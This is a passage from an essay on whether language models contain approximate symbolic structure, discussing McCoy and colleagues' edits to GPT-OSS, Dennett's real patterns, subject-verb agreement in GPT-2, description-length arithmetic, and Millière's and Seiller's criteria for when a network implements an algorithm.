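The equation describes how a network stores symbols, but not the steps an algorithm needs to operate on them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks actually multiply word vectors by position vectors, and they leave it to future work to explain how networks produce and use this structure. In the equation, each digit contributes separately, so nothing in the substituted vectors for −2 + 3 × −4 depends on the 3 and the 4 jointly. The vectors therefore cannot contain the product, −12, as an intermediate result. GPT-OSS's own layers must do the multiplication when it writes the answer, and the equation doesn't describe how.

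*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al.) provides some separate evidence about such steps. It describes three stages in abstract reasoning tasks. Attention components in early layers replace the words with abstract variables, those in middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and those in late layers look up the word for the predicted variable.

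Experimenters also have to choose the symbols and positions, and a poor choice can hide structure in the network. For example, researchers could read an Othello board linearly from a network's activations only after they labelled the pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

An equation can also include information that the network doesn't. For example, an equation with positions that count from both ends would perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the count from the right could have no effect. The equation for GPT-OSS assumes that every word's vector contains all the earlier words, but its success doesn't prove that they do. The edits provide some evidence about what the vectors contain. Editing a word's own vector was usually enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to another position worked much less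 well without also editing the vectors of other words, so these must contain some of the information about structure.

### Between implementation and elimination

McCoy and colleagues use their results to argue against both eliminativism and implementationalism, Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that successful networks merely implement symbol systems.

The case against elimination is the stronger of the two. The edits show that the parts of GPT-OSS's representations help determine what it does, as Antony and Levine required of symbolic explanations. When the task was to change a sentence's tense, editing the representations to move an adjective from the object to the subject had the right effect 98 per cent of the time. Most edits succeeded with a single vector for each word in each layer, though GPT-OSS's representation of a word may still vary with context, as Smolensky's patterns for coffee do.

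The main argument against implementation is that the edits worked only 90.3 per cent of the time, so GPT-OSS doesn't treat its internal symbols quite as a true symbol system would. But some edits may have failed because the fitted equation was slightly wrong, not because of how the network works. An implementationalist can also accept inexact numbers, because a calculator's voltages are inexact too. The list-reversing networks come close to an exact implementation of the symbolic structure for lists of up to six letters. The edits that worked on the wrong grammatical structure are better evidence against exact implementation, because they show a systematic influence of word order that a theory based only on grammatical positions would not predict.

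Limitivism also requires that networks approach exact symbols in some limit. McCoy and colleagues take no position on which limit matters, but their candidates are more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision, sharper versions of soft operations, and less noise. Smolensky proved that the electric-circuit network has such a limit, but nobody has yet shown that the deviations in language models shrink as any of these quantities changes. One could start to test this by fitting the equation to the same model at successive stages of training. For now, the evidence that these networks are approximately symbolic is much stronger than the evidence that they approach exact symbols in a limit.

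Griffiths, Lake, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, had already taken a different intermediate position. Using Marr's distinction, they argue that logic and grammar describe the problems that minds and language models must solve, while something like a neural network better describes the procedure. People once took the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words as evidence that the mind works with symbols. Networks now show similar abilities, so Griffiths and colleagues think it is no longer evidence for symbols in the procedure.

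The 2026 results weaken that argument, which assumes that networks achieve these abilities without symbols. If the networks' vectors contain approximate symbols, the abilities may be evidence of symbols after all. Griffiths and colleagues allowed for this, writing that networks might implement symbol systems or have nothing in common with them, and that the truth "likely falls somewhere in between". They also pointed out that people use symbolic systems to produce the text and code on which language models train. This could explain how a network develops symbolic structure that nobody designed into it.

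Public reaction to the study has so far been mostly news coverage. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that McCoy compared the symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern when one steps back. The comparison fits the way the structure is spread over many activations, but it leaves out that changing the structure in GPT-OSS changes what the model does next.

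In *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics*, Murphy (2026) simulated several ways a brain might combine words into larger groups. The ones that made the grouping easiest to decode from the simulated activity violated basic requirements of grammar. Murphy concludes that accurate decoding alone cannot establish which mechanism a system uses. Murphy doesn't discuss the study, but this criticism applies most directly to the full-stop experiments, which depended on separately trained decoders. It applies less to the edits to GPT-OSS, where the model itself had to respond to the change.

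## Grammar in language models

In English a verb agrees with its subject, so "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is not. A symbolic algorithm for this rule would find the subject, check whether it is singular or plural, and choose the matching verb. Language models mostly follow the rule, although nobody programmed it into them. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report results for GPT-2 on sentences in which other words separate the subject from the verb. GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in all cases with plural subjects and in 79 per cent of cases with singular subjects. People get about 85 per cent of such sentences right.

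The linguists Futrell and Mahowald argue that grammatical structure is real even if a model's inner workings match it only roughly. They take this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list. Exceptions to a rule then lengthen the description by an amount one can calculate, and a rule with exceptions may still be the best description available.

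### Black bars with noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs exist. People predict each other's behaviour very well by ascribing beliefs and desires, but a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single belief. Dennett looked for a position between treating beliefs as objects in the head and denying that they exist, and began with a much simpler case.

He had a program print six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. The program also changed some dots at random, from 1 per cent of them in the cleanest picture to half in the worst. The bars are still easy to see in the two pictures with 25 per cent of the dots changed, but nothing is left of them in the worst one.

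One can send an exact copy of a picture by listing all 900 of its dots, which takes 900 bits. By Dennett's test, the data contain a real pattern if any shorter description exists, even if nobody has found it. A shorter description of the cleanest picture is "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so the nine exceptions take only about 90 bits.

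Naming exceptions one by one soon becomes inefficient. The pictures with 25 per cent noise have about 225 exceptions each, which would take 2,250 bits to name, far more than the plain list. By this measure the pictures would contain no pattern, although anyone can see the bars. A more compact code for the exceptions gives a fairer result.

### What exceptions cost

Suppose a rule predicts *n* yes-or-no outputs and gets a share *p* of them wrong. The cheapest general way to correct it takes about *n* × *H*(*p*) bits, where

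*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The number of bits needed to specify which outputs are wrong depends on how many ways there are to choose them. There are roughly 2⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 outputs out of 10,000, so specifying one choice takes about 800 bits. For the pictures with 25 per cent noise, the formula gives 730 bits, so the bars are a real pattern if the rule for them takes fewer than 170 bits to state.

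The next table applies the formula to 10,000 outputs of a network, such as its choices between "is" and "are". A plain list of these outputs takes 10,000 bits.

| Share of outputs the rule gets wrong | Bits needed to correct the rule | Bits saved, before adding the rule itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 808 | 9,192 |
| 10% | 4,690 | 5,310 |
| 25% | 8,113 | 1,887 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0 |

A rule that fails a quarter of the time can thus still be a real pattern, provided that one can state it in fewer than 1,887 bits. Whether it is also the best description depends on the alternatives. Suppose a simple rule takes 200 bits to state, and a complicated rule that is always right takes 3,000. If the simple rule is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it takes 1,008 bits with its corrections, which is much shorter than the complicated rule. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it takes 4,890 bits, which is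 longer. The two descriptions are equally long at an error rate of just under 5 per cent.

Which rule gives the shorter description depends on the number of outputs as well as the error rate. The corrections to the simple rule get longer with each new output, while the exact rule stays the same length. If the simple rule keeps making mistakes, an exact rule of any fixed length will eventually give the shorter description. With 1 per cent errors, this happens after about 35,000 outputs.

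A network's weights describe its answers exactly. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, or roughly 2 billion bits if each takes 16. Suppose we test it on 10,000 sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural, and it does as well as in the figures above. The agreement rule then mispredicts 1,050 of its answers. Correcting these takes 4,846 bits if they could be anywhere, but 3,707 if we add that they all occur with singular subjects. At the lower rate, the weights become a shorter description of GPT-2's choices than the rule and its corrections only after more than five billion sentences.

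### Which inputs are counted

If a network always follows the agreement rule in simple sentences but produces random answers in complicated ones, how well it appears to follow the rule depends on the proportion of complicated sentences in the test.

| Complicated sentences among 10,000 | Rule's error rate | Cost if errors could be anywhere | Cost if we note where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 808 bits | 200 bits |
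| 5,000 | 25% | 8,113 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

The same network appears to follow the rule almost perfectly in the first test and not at all in the last. In the first two tests, the shortest description of its behavior limits the rule to simple sentences. On Dennett's view, a match that holds only in a limited domain therefore needs no special treatment, because stating a rule's limits is another way to shorten a description.

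The limits on a rule have to be short to state, however. Limiting it to "simple sentences" takes few bits, but limiting it to "sentences 1, 2, 4, 7 …" takes as many bits as listing the exceptions, because both lists contain the same information.

The exceptions to the agreement rule also depend on which outputs are compared. When Futrell and Mahowald compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" in the same sentence, GPT-2 preferred the wrong verb for 21 per cent of singular subjects and for no plural ones. They also compared the probability of the same verb after singular and plural subjects. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject, even in sentences where GPT-2 wrongly preferred "are", and "are" was more probable after a plural subject in 95 per cent of cases.

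### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy 900-dot picture of bars. Jones relies on the bars and expects to lose a third of the bets. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise and expects to lose only 5 per cent. Correcting Jones's errors takes about 823 bits and correcting Brown's takes about 258, so Brown's full description is shorter if the extra regularity takes fewer than 565 bits to state. Dennett still counts both patterns as real. Jones calculates less for each bet, can therefore place more bets, and may end up just as rich.

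The length of a description doesn't reflect this advantage, because a short description can take a long time to use. Dennett points out that scientists often accept errors in exchange for easier calculations, for example when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. They make the same trade when they use other idealized models.

Dennett then makes the stronger claim that two different patterns can be equally real. Suppose Jones and Brown ascribe different beliefs to the same woman and predict her behaviour from them. Both do well but fail on different occasions, and neither can use these successes and failures to improve. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact settles which beliefs she has. Similarly, two people might describe one device as two different Turing machines, each of which makes occasional errors, and disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett holds that the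 question of which machine it really is has no answer.

Two different rules could easily describe a network equally well. Suppose one rule makes the verb agree with the subject, and another makes it agree with the nearest noun. The rules disagree on 2,000 sentences out of 10,000, and the network follows each of them in half of these. Each rule is then wrong on 10 per cent of the sentences, and correcting its errors takes 4,690 bits. In a third description, the network follows both rules when they agree and may follow either when they don't. Correcting this description takes only 2,000 bits, so it is shorter overall if adding the second rule takes fewer than 2,690 bits. It also seems a more accurate account of the network than a choice between the two rules. When rival patterns are equally good, it may therefore be better to combine them.

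The combined description still does not explain why the network makes the verb agree with the subject in one sentence and with the nearest noun in another. Dennett accepts that a close look at the moments before a decision could favour Brown over Jones, but he regards this as moving to a more detailed level of description, which is usually far too laborious. Researchers can inspect and change a network's internal states on any sentence, so they can often settle in practice a question that Dennett considered closed.

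### Gliders and subjects

Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Some shapes last, such as the glider, a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where one will be without calculating every cell, as long as no stray cells get in its way.

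In principle, one can build a computer out of gliders and similar shapes, on a grid with about 10¹³ cells, and have it play chess. An observer who realised this could predict the next move by thinking about chess, which is far easier than updating trillions of cells. The prediction might fail, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way the chess moves are.

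Futrell and Mahowald expect the processes behind subject-verb agreement in a language model to be messy and varied, and to correspond only very noisily to categories such as "grammatical subject". They argue that this would not prove linguists wrong, and that the messy processes should not replace linguists' rules. They compare an account based only on those processes to the theory of aliens who predict human behaviour perfectly from atomic physics but have no idea that people want coffee. The aliens' theory would be accurate but extremely cumbersome, and it would miss what different coffee drinkers have in common.

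Futrell and Mahowald also use real patterns to explain why language models succeed. To predict the next word, a model has to compress the text that came before. They argue that if grammatical structure makes text easier to compress, it is part of the representation the model uses to compress it. But the same text can have several short descriptions, and a network need not use the one that linguists found. The categories found in models also differ somewhat from those in textbooks. For example, one study they cite found that a model represents grammatical subjects by degrees rather than as a yes-or-no category, with the subjects of passive verbs less subject-like than those of active verbs with an object.

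In *The language of real patterns*, the philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman (2026) asked whether these patterns are in the sentences people and models produce or in the processes that produce them. A pattern in the sentences alone wouldn't satisfy linguists in Chomsky's tradition, who want a theory of the mind. Nefdt and Ladyman also thought that the comparison with the Game of Life might be backwards, because complicated shapes emerge from simple, exact rules in the Game of Life, while in Futrell and Mahowald's account simple rules emerge from complicated processes.

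Futrell and Mahowald (2026) replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to this belief, yet ascribing it leads to correct predictions. This answers the second objection, because Dennett's test only requires the higher-level description to be short and doesn't restrict the underlying mechanism. The first objection is harder to answer, because a shorter description of a model's sentences is evidence about those sentences, and Futrell and Mahowald need further evidence for claims about the model's processing.

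Ladyman and Nefdt think that a pattern depends on modal structure, which concerns what would happen in other circumstances as well as what did happen. A scientific model can be good even if it captures only part of this structure, and two models can capture different parts. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they conclude that language models are good scientific models of certain aspects of human language to the extent that they capture its modal structure.

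### Does the network run the rule?

A lookup table would produce the same pattern of answers as a network that identified each sentence's subject, so a rule that summarizes a network's answers well does not show that the network runs that rule.

Dennett illustrated this with a second set of bar pictures, made by a program that had no rule about ten black and ten white dots. It scattered black dots around five centres, most densely in the middle, to make blurred bands. It then repeatedly picked a random strip three dots high and gave all its dots the majority colour. Sharp edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like the first set. Fodor expected the orderly appearance of human thought to come from an equally orderly process, with noise added later. In Dennett's second set, the order comes from many small events, none of which follows the rule for the bars.

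The two processes do leave different traces. In the first set, the edges almost always fall exactly after every tenth dot, while in the second they are more often one dot off. Dennett thought it could be reasonable to ignore such differences and describe both sets the same way. That is sensible if we only want to predict the dots, but if we want to know what produced them, the misplaced edges are the best evidence in the picture. Similarly, a language model's agreement errors can reveal more about its procedure than its correct answers do.

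Futrell and Mahowald argue that similar behaviour is likely to come from similar procedures. They rely on what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. If the principle holds, different systems that master language are likely to resemble each other. Resnik (2026), in *Are language models models?*, objected that sharks and dolphins face similar problems in finding prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. The principle may hold for some hard problems, but it can't replace examining the network. The networks that learned clock arithmetic show that one task can have more than one solution.

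In *Keeping it real*, Millière (2026) argued that Futrell and Mahowald should make a stronger claim, that language models implement specific algorithms for linguistic tasks. He considered "real pattern" too weak a term because many stable statistical regularities qualify, whereas an algorithm specifies which states a system goes through and in what order. He proposed testing claims about algorithms with interchange interventions, for example by changing the model's internal record of the subject from singular to plural and checking whether the verb changes too. Because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm, he also required that the mapping be reasonably simple and that the algorithm predict what happens under new interventions and on unfamiliar kinds of input.

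In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) intervened on the hidden states of language models to test whether they process related grammatical constructions alike. In "I know what the mechanics fixed", the word "what" is the object of "fixed" although it comes earlier. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place after "fixed" a gap, and they find the same relation in questions, relative clauses and several other constructions. "I know that the mechanics fixed" has no filler, so an object still has to follow. Exchanging the right part of the hidden state between these two beginnings should therefore change whether a model predicts an object. Boguraev and colleagues found that such interventions carry over from one construction to another, which suggests that the models process the constructions partly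 alike. How well they carried over also depended on how common the constructions are, the type of filler and the surrounding words, which would not be expected if the models applied a single uniform rule.

McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS-20b succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, which allows a similar test. At that rate, recording which of 10,000 edits failed would take about 4,600 bits. The symbolic description is therefore a real pattern in how the model responds to interventions, as well as in its ordinary answers.

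This suggests that we can combine Dennett's view with Millière's by including the results of interventions in the data that the rule has to compress. The lookup table and the network that identifies subjects then have different patterns. A rule that describes only the ordinary answers will have so many exceptions under intervention that it saves no bits on those results. A rule that describes the processing will save bits on both the ordinary answers and the intervention results, and its number of exceptions under intervention will measure how approximate the implementation is.

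Futrell and Mahowald welcomed Millière's programme but expected less tidy results. In their first article, they imagined finding a single neuron that was positive exactly when one word stood in a certain grammatical relation to another, but added that no experiment would ever be so clean. In their reply, they wrote that anyone who requires a circuit that "clearly, losslessly, and exactly implements a certain function" won't find one in a brain or a giant neural network. They expect researchers may have to accept "shades of gray" in linguistic algorithms.

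Millière never required an exact circuit, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many exceptions researchers will find. The reply's prediction is plausible because a trained model learns grammar from text in which grammar is only one of many influences on the next word. Model size is not the reason, since even a model with 1.5 billion parameters got every test sum right after an AI agent wrote an addition procedure into its weights.

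### New inputs and stricter tests

A pattern can be real in one set of sentences and absent from another. On Dennett's definition, a pattern that fails on new inputs is still real in the old data, because it still allows a shorter description of them. But someone who discovered the pattern in the old data and bet on it in new cases would lose, and Dennett defended Jones by arguing that a person relying on an illusion would be broke.

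The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore added two conditions in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). The pattern must be projectible, meaning it supports predictions about cases beyond the data in which someone found it. It must also carry information that no other real pattern provides with less computation, which excludes accurate but redundant descriptions.

For the two agreement rules, suppose the subject and the nearest noun have the same number in 9,500 of 10,000 sentences. In the other 500, the network's verb agrees with the subject 450 times and with the nearest noun 50 times. The network makes no other errors. Correcting the nearest-noun rule takes 2,648 bits and correcting the subject rule takes 454, so both are good compressions. But in the first 9,500 sentences the two rules give the same answer, and the nearest noun is easier to find than the subject. By the stricter standard,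 only the 500 sentences where the rules disagree count in favor of the subject rule.

Ahuja and colleagues, whose experiment Futrell and Mahowald describe, removed such sentences from the training data. They trained language models on English-like text in which the verb always came right next to its subject, so both rules fitted every training sentence. They then tested the models on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The models preferred the verb that agreed with the subject. Fit to the training text could not explain this preference, so it came from something about the models or their training. This makes the result better evidence for the subject rule than any number of further sentences of the original kind.

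The training objective can also determine which rule a network learns. In an earlier study, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on grammatical structure.

Other patterns extend less far. *Machine yearning* (Murphy, Morosi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models learned restrictions on fillers and gaps that differ from those observed by speakers of English and Norwegian. If a model agrees with people on common sentences but departs from them on rare ones, the human rule is projectible only to other common sentences. Ladyman and Ross's condition does not by itself settle how projectible a pattern has to be. Newton's mechanics also fails outside a certain range, yet everyone accepts that it describes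 something. A pattern seems projectible enough if its range extends well beyond the cases already examined and can be stated without first checking where the rule succeeds.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a different addition to Dennett's test. A physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can faithfully compute the translation from the system to the pattern. This rules out mappings that work like a lookup table, because a program containing such a table is at least as long as the table. The test would also count against a mapping with many adjustable parameters, even if every intervention based on that mapping succeeded. Unlike a ban on all non-linear mappings, the test would accept a curved representation if a short formula described the curve.

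### Programs without a short description

Dennett's test requires a short description of what a system does, whereas Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, requires a short description of the program that does it. In Seiller's theory, an algorithm is a diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation on data, such as "replace *x* by the remainder after dividing by *y*". A program implements the algorithm if replacing every label with code that carries out the operation can produce that program.

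A complete list of a neural network's matrix multiplications would technically be such a diagram. Seiller thinks it shouldn't count as informative, because people are supposed to be able to understand and communicate algorithms. He therefore calls an algorithm succinct only if it is much smaller than the program, meaning that the ratio of its size to the program's approaches zero as programs get larger. For example, the algorithm's maximum size might be the square root of the program's, so a program of a million bits would need an algorithm of at most 1,000 bits.

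Seiller proves by counting that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as program size increases. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of a million bits but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, nearly all these programs have no description that short. Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect a network with generic weights to have a succinct algorithm.

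This argument depends on the fixed procedure. Seiller's basic definition allows a diagram with just one step, labelled with the whole task, which every program for the task implements. This diagram is very short but explains nothing. Excluding it requires deciding in advance which operations count as basic and how to carry them out, and a network might have a succinct algorithm under one choice but not another.

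Training also makes a network's weights far from generic. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms, and suggests looking for them in the structure of the training data. But a short description of the weights need not be an algorithm in the relevant sense. For the network that learned addition modulo 113, the training program, the choice of examples and the random starting point determine every weight. A few pages of code can specify all three, but they don't describe how the network adds by treating numbers as angles on a clock.

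Seiller's definition also allows no exceptions. A network that followed a short rule 99 per cent of the time would not count as implementing that rule, although the rule would easily pass Dennett's test. Seiller mentions implementation up to some error, and programs that converge towards an algorithm, as subjects for future work.

A language model as a whole probably has no short algorithm, because its weights store names, dates, spellings and countless other facts as well as grammar, and no short procedure could generate them all. The agreement rule only has to describe the model's choice of verb forms, and researchers can test how well it does so without a short description of the rest of the model.
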